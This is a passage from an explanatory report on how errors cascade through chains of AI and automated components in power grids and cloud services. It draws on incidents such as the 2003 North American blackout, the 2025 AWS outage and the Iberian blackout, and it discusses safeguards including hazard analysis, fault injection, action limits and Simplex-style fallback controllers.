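Meng and colleagues' results are weakened by a comparison on the larger grid, where a fixed rule that ran every generator at half power won almost as often as the agent. The gap was eight runs in 1,000, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also report that most of the agent's actions were similar, so it may have learned something close to a fixed rule. But the half-power rule did much worse on the smaller grid, winning 85.6 per cent of runs, and running every generator at full power won only 8.4 per cent on the larger one. The agent did well on both grids, although the researchers trained a separate model for each.

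In the line-switching study, the best agent reduced the number of lost lines by 15 to 21 per cent on three test grids. It reduced the lost load by more than 24 per cent on the two smaller grids but by only 4.8 per cent on the largest. Sami and colleagues also found that switching lines at random on the 39-node grid raised the number of lines out of service from 19.2 without intervention to 24, and that the conventional rule did even worse.

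Liu and Tian come closest to a working chain of AI components, because their controller acts on the predictor's output. The share of runs with a grid failure fell from 53.3 to 12.2 per cent. The controller uses predictions five steps ahead but carries out only one action before it reads the grid's actual state and plans again, so prediction errors have little time to build up. Liu and Tian also checked which predictions were reliable, and they left the predicted number of line trips out of the controller's decision because it ranked the remedies too unreliably.

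Most of these tests use small or simplified grids. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) stabilised a simplified British grid after single-line faults, but training for combinations of faults would have taken too much computing. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, agents still struggle in adversarial settings. Marchesini and colleagues (2025) developed the *RL2Grid* benchmark with grid operators and concluded that real grids need new algorithms.

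### Larger reserves and unstable loops

*The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed RAND study, used a model of the power system to examine several applications of AI. RAND's popular article describes the team's results for one bitterly cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours improved reserves but hardly affected prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

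These findings are compatible with the drift in RAND's game. In the cascade simulations, one trained controller commands the whole grid, reads its state correctly and is rewarded when the grid does well. Such a controller could move the game's generator and aggregator from 40 to 100 megawatts together, but in the game each player has its own payoff and moves alone. A program that helps when one operator uses it can therefore still cause trouble when many do. Van Soest and colleagues reached a similar but milder conclusion, that combining AI applications would not necessarily improve energy security across the board.

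The studies also measure different things. The cold-week model estimates how much spare energy a useful application adds, and the paper covers unexpected behaviour separately, in a list of risks. Spare energy lets a grid tolerate larger errors but doesn't change how fast they grow.

On the island, the faulty forecaster produced a loop gain of 1.1, and an error of 0.2 megawatts used up the reserve of 1 megawatt after 17 cycles. Suppose AI in the island's buildings doubles the reserve to 2 megawatts. With 1.5 megawatts of flexible load, the error stops growing at 1.65 megawatts, so the larger reserve covers it and nobody loses power. If new chargers later raise the flexible load to 3 megawatts, the error can grow enough to use up the doubled reserve, which runs out after 25 cycles.

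## Incident reports from automated infrastructure

Real outages can begin with failures that the designers of a simulation never thought to include. The five outages described here involved conventional software, fixed rules and electrical protection, and no official account lists trained models acting on one another's output as a cause. The outages are evidence of how automatic systems spread a failure, but not of how often AI components do so. Crichton and colleagues found that there was no clear reporting channel, so a cascade between AI components could also go unreported.

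### The silent alarm of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Before it began, two control rooms had lost important software that contained no trained models. MISO's state estimator was effectively out of use from 12:15, and the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility, failed shortly after 14:14.

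According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. It kept running but finished nothing, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory buffer. Operators rely on alarms because they cannot watch every reading on a grid, so they assumed nothing was wrong when no alarms came that afternoon.

At 14:41 the main server failed. A backup server took over automatically, as designed, but it received the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. The backup could have replaced broken hardware, but the fault was in the software it received. Similarly, a second computer running the same demand forecaster would not protect against a wrong forecast, because it would make the same forecast from the same data.

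With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to update. Paper charts on the control-room wall kept scrolling, but their pens repeated the last valid measurement as a flat line. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures because each one had automatically paged them. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server. The start-up checks correctly showed that all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and the operators didn't know the alarms had failed. A check that only confirms a program is running would also pass a forecaster that delivers a wrong number every five minutes.

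#### Three lines in 36 minutes

Meanwhile FirstEnergy lost three major lines.

| Time | Line | Load when it failed, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton | 93% |

All three lines hit overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency rating. Each loss shifted power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna-Juniper failed, the load on Star-South Canton rose from an estimated 82 per cent of its normal rating to 120 per cent.

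People at several companies each had some of the information about the line outages. AEP, a neighbouring utility, told FirstEnergy that the Star-South Canton line had briefly tripped at 14:27, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. MISO received a signal at 15:05 that breakers had opened, but its software didn't link those breakers to the Harding-Chamberlin line. MISO staff learned from a log that evening that the line had been lost.

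AEP and PJM saw that Star-South Canton was overloaded, and at 15:35 they began arranging to cut 350 megawatts of electricity trades to relieve it. They didn't know that Hanna-Juniper had already failed. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators stopped to find out why this one was so large, and the line failed while they were discussing it. The delay probably made no difference, since the investigators later calculated that the cut would hardly have helped because the line was mainly carrying power for local customers.

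MISO's estimator completed a run at 15:41, after staff had manually corrected the status of a line. That was 36 minutes after the first of FirstEnergy's lines failed and within a minute of the third failure. The length of the estimator's outage was hard to establish. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, an interim report published by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force in November 2003, had described the estimator as out of service for most of the time between 12:37 and 15:34.

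#### Finding the software fault

FirstEnergy's operators told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, about 88 minutes after the alarm program stalled. The two groups discussed a complete restart of the control system but decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state and a restart would have taken away the tools that still worked. Late that day, in a call with the supplier, GE, the company concluded that only a complete restart would have fixed the problem. The alarm program had failed before, but never in this way, and the staff had not recognised the fault.

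NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation for the blackout. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the responsibility on the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The software and organisational accounts are compatible, because the stalled program explains why the operators saw no alarms but not why nobody had a routine for noticing their absence. An investigation of an AI failure would be similarly incomplete if it concluded only that the model was wrong.

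### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing capacity to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage that began in its database service in northern Virginia lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted thousands of websites and apps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a conflict between two copies of one program and attributes none of the failures to machine learning.

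DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services use. To reach it, a program first looks up its address in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS uses two programs to keep that directory up to date. The Planner regularly writes a plan that assigns traffic to machines, and the Enactor installs the latest plan in the directory. Three copies of the Enactor work independently in different locations, so if one stops, the others can carry on.

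The conflict developed in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the installed one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then, and it didn't check again.
4. The faster Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age.

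All the addresses for the regional database disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also left the directory in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Having three Enactors protected AWS if one stopped, but not if one was slow. The scheduler on the invented island could make the same mistake if it confirmed that its forecast was the latest, calculated for ten minutes and then sent its instructions without checking again, because a newer forecast could have arrived in the meantime.

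AWS's engineers identified the directory as the source at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes into the outage, and restored it by 2:25. The original fault lasted less than a fifth of the total outage. Most of the disruption came afterwards, as other automatic systems tried to recover.

#### An overloaded recovery

EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, tracks its physical servers through leases, which are temporary claims that a management program renews every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was unreachable. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and the program put them back in the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

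Suppose such a program can handle 100 servers a minute, and requests expire after waiting five minutes. It clears a queue of 400 in four minutes, but in a queue of 1,000, the second half of the requests expire before their turn. If the program still spends time on the expired requests and adds new attempts behind them, the new attempts expire too. The program then works at full speed without making progress, even though the original fault is gone.

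AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, its engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management machines, which emptied their queues. All the servers had leases again by 5:28.

#### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The program that gives new virtual computers their network settings was the next to fall behind, starting at 6:21 a.m., so new computers started up before they could communicate properly. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, use automatic health checks to find machines that don't respond. These checks began to fail on working machines whose network settings hadn't fully arrived. The load balancers removed those machines from service and put them back when the next check succeeded.

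All this switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered another automatic rule. That rule took capacity out of service across an entire zone, a group of data centres, although much of it was healthy. Some applications no longer had enough machines to carry their traffic. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the rule off, and the connection errors stopped. Normal accident theory predicts this kind of harm from added safety devices. Here the device correctly followed its rule, which classed machines as broken when their network settings were only late.

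A smaller failure that night is closer to what might happen with a faulty AI component. Amazon's customer support site had moved to another region as planned. Its designers had also built it to bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The safeguard couldn't detect the problem because the system, unlike the failed controllers in Korkali and colleagues' simulations, stayed online.

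The times and mechanisms all come from AWS. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* criticises AWS's summary for not explaining why the outage took so long to resolve. It also reports a claim by The Register, a technology news site, that AWS had lost staff who knew the systems well. Readers cannot use the summary to test that claim because it gives the times of the engineers' successful steps but little information about their failed attempts.

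### Data centres that left the grid together

In two grid incidents in northern Virginia, data centres' automatic protection disconnected many sites at almost the same moment. The protection follows fixed rules. The data centres were involved as electricity customers, and whether their computers were running AI made no difference.

On 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. The line then reconnected automatically. Lines are commonly set up to do this because many short circuits, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This one hadn't cleared, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. Six dips occurred within 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds.

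NERC's *Incident Review* explains why that pattern was so disruptive. Batteries can carry a data centre through a brief dip, and it then normally returns to grid power. But some sites count the dips and, typically after three in one minute, switch to backup generators until somebody reconnects them by hand. The dips began at about 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds, so the third came well within the minute. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that point, out of roughly 1,500 in total.

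Both rules are reasonable on their own, because retrying the line often restores it without human help, and repeated dips are a sensible reason for a data centre to stop relying on the grid. NERC attributes most of the lost demand to the interaction between the two rules. A counter set to five dips would not have triggered, because no one-minute period contained more than four.

The loss was large because many sites reacted to the same signal in a similar way. Suppose 100 data centres each use 15 megawatts. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of disconnecting during a disturbance, the grid would lose 150 megawatts on average and practically never all 1,500. If they all disconnect at the third dip and detect the same dips, the grid loses all 1,500 every time. Trained fault detectors from one supplier could also make sites disconnect together, even though nobody had written down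 the shared rule.

#### A larger loss two years later

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line in the area, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused overheating. The relays again worked correctly, the line went through several reconnection attempts, and data centres moved to backup power. PJM put the total loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of this kind it had experienced. Data centres also caused a loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025.

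According to PJM, the fault caused the first 2,970 megawatts of demand to disconnect. That loss raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. If so, disconnections were causing more disconnections in a feedback loop. The second wave was about 37 per cent as large as the first, so the disturbance was shrinking, but two waves are too few to estimate a loop gain.

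The published times leave some doubt about this explanation. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's measurements alongside preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. PJM measured a drop in demand of 3,779 megawatts by 7:56:45, but Dominion puts the second wave almost a minute later, at 7:57:40. There were two more attempts to reconnect the line in the 15 seconds before that, so new voltage dips may also have contributed to the second wave.

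The grid had no serious trouble. Automatic switches and operators disconnected equipment that had been supporting the voltage, and PJM reduced generation. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were too sensitive and should have stayed connected, since the relays had cleared the fault normally. The owners' priority, however, is to keep their computers and cooling equipment running.

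Grid operators also know little about these customers' protection settings. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated about 33,300 megawatts of operating data-centre demand and found that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance. The rules that made the sites disconnect in 2024 were easy to understand, but NERC learned about them from the owners after the event, so planners could not have foreseen the disconnections from their own models. Readable AI components would be equally hard to predict if their owners kept the settings private.

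### Thirty-two seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. The panel does not list a trained model among the causes.

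Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise it. Many generators in Spain were absorbing reactive power that day. When high voltage made one disconnect, the grid lost that absorption, so the voltage rose further and made the next disconnection more likely.

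| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first event in the table. Nineteen seconds passed between the first and second losses, but only about one between the second and third. An operator would hardly have had time to read the first alarm. In 2003, by contrast, FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour after losing the first line before the blackout became unstoppable.

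Voltages had begun to vary noticeably at about 10:30, and in the half-hour before the collapse power oscillated across the grid. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations, but their measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dropped during the oscillations. In Spain, operators had to reconnect the reactors manually. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity there was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

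Automatic emergency plans in both countries disconnected customers, but they couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting demand helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so part of the response added to the problem. A fallback for AI components could have the same weakness if its designers prepared for the wrong kind of failure.

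According to Digital Substation, the operators' joint calculations that morning had all shown the grid to be secure against the loss of any single element. These calculations don't cover many power plants disconnecting within seconds because of high voltage. The panel found that many protection settings either broke the applicable rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before plants began to disconnect.

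#### The argument over renewables

The Iberian blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts rejected the claim that these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026).

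The panel found problems with both renewable and conventional plants. Many renewable plants in Spain kept a fixed ratio between the energy they delivered and the reactive power they absorbed, so they did nothing to counter a rise in voltage. Some also changed their output very quickly, which made the voltage jump. Conventional plants were supposed to help control voltage but did not do so effectively. Some failed to follow their voltage-control targets at least 75 per cent of the time, as the rules required, and faced no financial penalty. The panel considers the solutions technically feasible already, so the way Spain operated and regulated its plants is a better explanation than the presence of renewables alone.

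The panel published its final report almost eleven months after the blackout. It concluded that the blackout had no single cause and left questions of liability to the national authorities. Although the panel had 49 members and a legal mandate to investigate, it took far longer to explain the cascade than an operator can wait to decide whether to trust the same equipment again.

### The incidents compared

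| Incident | First fault | Path of spread | Feedback | What operators could see | Time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Stalled alarm program; separately, a line touching a tree | Backup server; then from line to line | Each lost line loaded the others | Outdated screens, phone calls and no alarms | 88 minutes for operators to report the missing alarms; the remedy late that day |
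| AWS, October 2025 | An old plan overwriting a new one | Database, virtual computers, network settings, load balancers | Retries lengthened queues; failing checks overloaded the checker | Errors and delays, but misleading health checks | 50 minutes to locate the first fault |
| Virginia, July 2024 | Failed surge protection on a line | Repeated voltage dips to data centres' counters | None reported | A sudden drop in demand, but not the customers' rules | NERC's review six months later |
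| Virginia, July 2026 | Conductor pulled out of its fitting | Voltage dips to data centres, then possibly high voltage | Lost demand raised voltage | Demand and voltage within a minute | Preliminary findings after 15 days |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rising voltage, followed by generator disconnections | From generator to generator through the voltage | Each disconnection raised the voltage | Voltage changes for two hours, then seconds of collapse | Final report after almost eleven months |

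The times to diagnosis measure different things. AWS located its first fault within an hour, but its engineers still had to work out how to recover the services that depended on the failed component. The Iberian panel had to explain a whole blackout and recommend changes.

In all five cases, some of the equipment that spread the failure was meant to protect something. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program, Amazon's health checks removed working machines, and data centres disconnected from the grid to protect their computers. The Spanish generators disconnected because of high voltage, and relays in Ohio switched off overloaded lines. Each responded to conditions at its own site or in its own service, and none was designed to account for the effect of many others doing the same. The fault detectors on the invented island would have this weakness whether or not they used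 machine learning.

### Failures that never become reports

Incidents like these are a poor sample of what goes wrong. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel has a legal duty to investigate major grid incidents, but a fault that fades after two steps seldom gets such an inquiry. An engineer who reads only the inquiries will overestimate how readily errors spread. If 1,000 errors enter a system in a year and ten of them grow into outages, the true rate is 1 per cent, but the rate among errors in the outage reports is 100 per cent because the reports cover only those ten.

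The same bias makes it hard to tell causes from ordinary conditions. Suppose an operator had dismissed a warning call in nine of those ten outages, and also in 891 of the 990 cases that ended harmlessly. The rate is 90 per cent in both groups, so the dismissals don't help predict which errors will grow. In the outage reports alone, however, they would look like an important cause. To tell the difference, investigators would need records of the harmless cases, which companies have much less reason to collect.

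Investigators found some of these harmless failures only because the 2003 blackout followed them. FirstEnergy's alarm program had broken down before. Its automatic generation control stopped twice that day without causing harm, and on another day no one outside the company might have recorded it. AWS describes the flaw in its directory software as latent, meaning it was present before the outage but had not yet caused one.

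Slow failures are probably missing from incident reports because they have no clear starting point. When the island's demand forecaster learns from demand that the scheduler held back, no breaker opens and no alarm sounds. In Texas, wrong data went unnoticed for more than six months and came to light because a market team was looking for odd prices.

The bias can also hide successful human intervention. If an operator rejects a bad schedule and no failure follows, the best evidence that people can stop a cascade may be a line in a control-room log. Inquiries into large outages mostly record cases where people failed to intervene or intervened too late.

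Studying smaller events helps, as the Virginia data centres show. The 2024 disconnection caused no serious trouble, but NERC investigated it. In January 2025 it warned that the risk could grow quickly, and advised utilities to consider voltage-sensitive customers when they set lines to reconnect automatically. Eighteen months later, data centres in the same area again disconnected from the grid during attempts to reconnect a faulty line, and the loss was two and a half times as large.

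## Safeguards and the tests behind them

The faulty forecaster on the invented island is part of a loop with a gain of 1.1, so errors grow. To stop this, the engineers can find the loop on a diagram, catch the growth in a test, limit what the scheduler may do, switch to a simpler program, or rely on an operator to notice. Few tests have covered a whole chain of trained models, so the evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from calculation, ordinary software and tests of single controllers.

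### Mapping the dependencies

A dependency map shows which components use each output, which sensors they share, and which records engineers used to train them. It also shows where an error can travel and where a path loops back on itself, but it can't stop an error by itself.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with seven other agencies, recommends an inventory of AI components and of the other components that rely on them. That is more than New York's order requires, since a list of uses need not show any links. But an inventory of live connections could miss the island's slowest loop, which runs through the log that engineers use for retraining.

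The engineers would find the loops by starting at the scheduler and following each arrow on the map until it ends or returns to the scheduler. One path goes through the flexible load, the meters and the forecaster, and returns after one cycle. A second goes through the feeder currents to a fault detector, whose breaker changes the metered demand. A third goes through the training log and returns months later. The main drawback is that the map must be kept up to date. If the water company starts using the forecast without telling anyone, the map is wrong from that day, which is why Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to a model's output.

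### Hazard analysis of one instruction

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, looks for dangerous interactions between components, even when every component works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each control action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might behave in these dangerous ways.

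On the island, one such action is the scheduler's instruction to restart delayed load.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The scheduler never gives it | Cold stores stay off and food spoils |
| The scheduler gives it to everything at once | The current jumps, and a fault detector opens a breaker |
| The scheduler gives it too early | Load returns before a slow generator has raised its output |
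| The scheduler stops too soon | Only half the pumps restart, and a water tank runs dry |

In the second row, for example, every jump of more than 0.6 megawatts within a second in the detector's training data might have come from a real fault. In that case, the detector will probably open the breaker if 1.5 megawatts of pumps and chargers restart together, although neither program has malfunctioned.

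The analysts would then ask how this could happen. The scheduler may have data on how much current the feeder can carry but none on the detector. In that case, a rule could make it restart 0.5 megawatts of chargers at a time, a minute apart. The chargers could also restart together without an instruction if the supplier gave them all the same restart time after a lost connection. A random delay in each charger would prevent this where the scheduler's rule could not. The scheduler could instead warn the detector before each restart, but this would add a link between the two systems, and a false warning could make the detector ignore a real fault.

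STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, and analysts can't examine an action that is missing from their diagram. If a detector is opaque, they may also not know that it reacts at 0.6 megawatts until they test it.

### Testing the whole chain

Replaying past data through all the components can show whether the scheduler has adapted to the old forecaster's errors, but it cannot measure feedback. To measure feedback, the engineers need to plant errors (a method called fault injection) in a simulated island whose load follows the schedule.

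The engineers could add 0.2 megawatts to one forecast and compare the run with an identical run without the added error. After one cycle, the two runs would differ by 0.12 megawatts with the old forecaster and by 0.22 with the new one. Dividing by 0.2 gives loop gains of 0.6 and 1.1, which the engineers could measure before the new forecaster controlled any real load. They would have to repeat the test with larger errors and on hot evenings, since a trained model has no single gain. They should also test with frozen readings, late forecasts and plausible but wrong values. Amazon's 2025 outage began with a slow program, and a test that only switched copies off would not have reproduced it.

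CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with quick, simplified tests of an AI system, then testing it on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulation. The AI system would enter production for further testing only after these stages. This approach would also suit a whole chain of AI components, but the agencies do not specifically recommend testing several components together.

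Such tests depend on the accuracy of the simulation. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) compared a mathematical model of a microgrid with a detailed industry simulator. For three arrangements of equipment, the average difference in voltage was between 0.04 and 0.12 per cent. However, this compares one model with another. Voltage also follows known physical laws, and it would be harder to simulate the times at which islanders plug in their cars.

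The tests also take time, because a change to any component can alter the whole loop. If three teams each update a model once a month, the island needs 36 tests of the chain a year. Testing each month's updates together would reduce that to 12, but a failed test would not show which update was responsible.

#### Introducing an update in stages

Companies often run a new model in shadow mode first, where it produces outputs but nothing acts on them. On the island, this would reveal crashes and poor forecasts but not the growing error, because the old forecaster would still determine the load shifts.

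The next stage might let the new forecaster control a fifth of the flexible load. If both forecasters read the island's total demand, the combined loop gain is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.70, so the trial looks safe. At half the load, the gain is 0.85. It reaches 1 when the new forecaster controls 80 per cent of the load, and above that share errors grow. The engineers could foresee this if they measured the gain at the first two stages and extended the line, but not if they only checked that nothing had gone wrong so far.

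Staged updates limit the damage from a bad model if engineers keep the old version ready to reinstall. But the two versions run side by side for a while, which gives the engineers another combination to test.

### Limits on the size and speed of actions

A limit on actions works even if nobody knows why a model is wrong. Suppose the engineers cap the scheduler's total load shift at about 0.27 megawatts. The new forecaster carries 1.1 times the shift into its next forecast, so the carried-over error cannot exceed 0.3 megawatts. A single error of 0.2 megawatts grows to 0.22, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.29, then stays at 0.3.

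The cap stops the error from growing, but the error never fades, because the gain is still above one for errors smaller than the cap. If the forecaster also adds a new error of 0.2 megawatts in the same direction every cycle, the total settles at 0.5 megawatts, half of the island's 1-megawatt reserve. Without the cap, the total would reach 1.85 megawatts before the island ran out of flexible load to shift.

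The engineers could clear the carried-over error by shifting no load for one cycle, but a new error of 0.01 megawatts would grow to the cap within 36 cycles. A lasting repair has to lower the gain. If the scheduler moved only 0.5 megawatts per megawatt of forecast error, instead of 0.8, the gain would fall to 0.5 × 1.25 × 1.1, or about 0.69, and errors would shrink toward zero.

The cap also applies when the forecast is right, so on a busy evening the scheduler could use less than a fifth of the 1.5 megawatts of flexible load, and generators would have to cover the rest. RAND's simulated game had a similar trade-off. Restricting the AI operators' choices stopped the drift but left a score well short of the best.

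A limit on how fast the load shift can change instead delays the loss of the reserve. If the shift can change by only 0.05 megawatts per cycle, the scheduler responds to a sudden 0.2-megawatt error with only a quarter of the usual change. The remaining error still grows by 10 per cent per cycle, at first in steps small enough to stay under the limit, and uses up the reserve after 34 cycles instead of 17. With five-minute cycles, this gives the operator almost an hour and a half longer to notice. But if a generator failed, the scheduler would need 30 cycles, or two and a half hours, to shift all the flexible load, so the engineers would need a separate rule for emergencies.

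### Handing control to a simpler program

In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, an AI serves as the advanced controller and normally runs the equipment. A decision module checks each action the AI proposes and hands control to a simpler, verified conventional controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

Damare and colleagues tested a version of this design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The advanced controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage at the solar panels, and the simpler one was a standard droop controller, which adjusts its output in proportion to a deviation. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of its target.

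The decision module uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Its mathematical conditions ensure that if h is positive when the simpler controller takes over, that controller can keep the system safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the module predicts the value of h one step ahead if the network's proposed action goes through. It then subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction, λ, and switches controllers if

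predicted h − λ ≤ 0.

For example, suppose λ is 0.01. If the prediction is 0.07, the network stays in control. If the prediction is 0.005, subtracting λ gives −0.005, so the module switches. It also switches if the voltage or another quantity could leave the range where the calculation is valid.

To check that the module didn't switch unnecessarily early, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps. The voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2 steps, about nine milliseconds later.

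They also searched for inputs that would make the neural network fail. From 100,000 starting states in each of three arrangements, they found eight, six and five that made the network break the voltage limit when it ran alone. With the decision module, the voltage stayed within the limit in all 19 cases.

The simpler controller took between 102 and 116 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 to 81 for the network. The module limited the slowdown by returning control to the network within a few hundredths of a second after an attack. In 300 ordinary runs, it never switched to the simpler controller.

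While the simpler controller was running, the system retrained the network on its mistake. With the two more cautious settings for returning control to the network, it no longer failed on any of the inputs that had previously caused errors, but with the least cautious setting it still failed on some. Such retraining helps a single controller but is risky in a chain, because it changes one component without retesting the others.

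The safety guarantee covers one controller and one property. It requires an accurate mathematical model of the equipment, and the researchers left noisy systems for later work. A false reading could therefore cause the decision module to make a wrong decision. The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of the instructions from upstream, so a bad forecast could use up the island's reserve while the voltage stayed normal.

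Proving in advance that a fallback is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. This allows a more capable fallback, but the checks still have to be correct. In the paper's case study, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

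A simple fallback can also allow an error to persist. If the island replaced its faulty forecaster with a persistence forecast, which repeats the last reading, the whole load shift would enter the next forecast. The loop gain would be 0.8 × 1.25 × 1 = 1, so an existing error would never fade. The average demand at the same hour over recent weeks would work better, because today's load shifts hardly affect it. But it would not predict unusual demand on a particular evening, so the island would need more reserve while using it.

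### Independent sensors and complete logs

If one of the island's fault detectors had its own voltage sensor, it would no longer rely on the current sensor that they all share. The benefit also depends on how the detectors' decisions are combined. The figures below are based on the assumption that there are 50 faults a year, that each detector misses 1 per cent of them and trips by mistake once a year, and that the detectors have no remaining shared causes of error.

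| Who can open the breaker | Mistaken trips | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 a year | 1 every 2 years |
| Either of two detectors | 2 a year | 1 every 200 years |
| Two detectors that must agree | Almost none | 1 a year |

An independent sensor can prevent missed faults or mistaken trips, but a simple rule for combining two detectors doesn't prevent both. The choice of rule depends on which error does more harm on the feeder. Staff can also use separate sensors, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training them to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage and temperature readings or their own senses.

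Logs can help prevent future cascades by making the cause of a past one easier to find, though they seldom stop a cascade in progress. The guidance recommends logging times, inputs and outputs. For a chain of models, the log should also record each model's version, because a model that failed may have been replaced before anyone investigates.

The clocks have to agree as well. Suppose the scheduler restarts some chargers at 18:00:00 and a detector opens a breaker two seconds later. If the detector's clock is five seconds slow, the log shows the breaker opening at 17:59:57, before the restart that caused it. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the scheduler was responding to an outage. Fault detectors take readings so often that storing all of them may be expensive, but they can keep a short rolling record and save it permanently whenever a breaker opens.

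### What human approval can catch

A person can catch an error if it looks wrong, if they have independent information to check it against, and if they have time to act. An island operator who knows that the school is closed can reject a forecast that assumes a normal Monday. In the last seconds before the Iberian blackout, nobody had time to approve or reject anything. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

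Having enough time does not guarantee careful checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without it. They also followed some of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted them.

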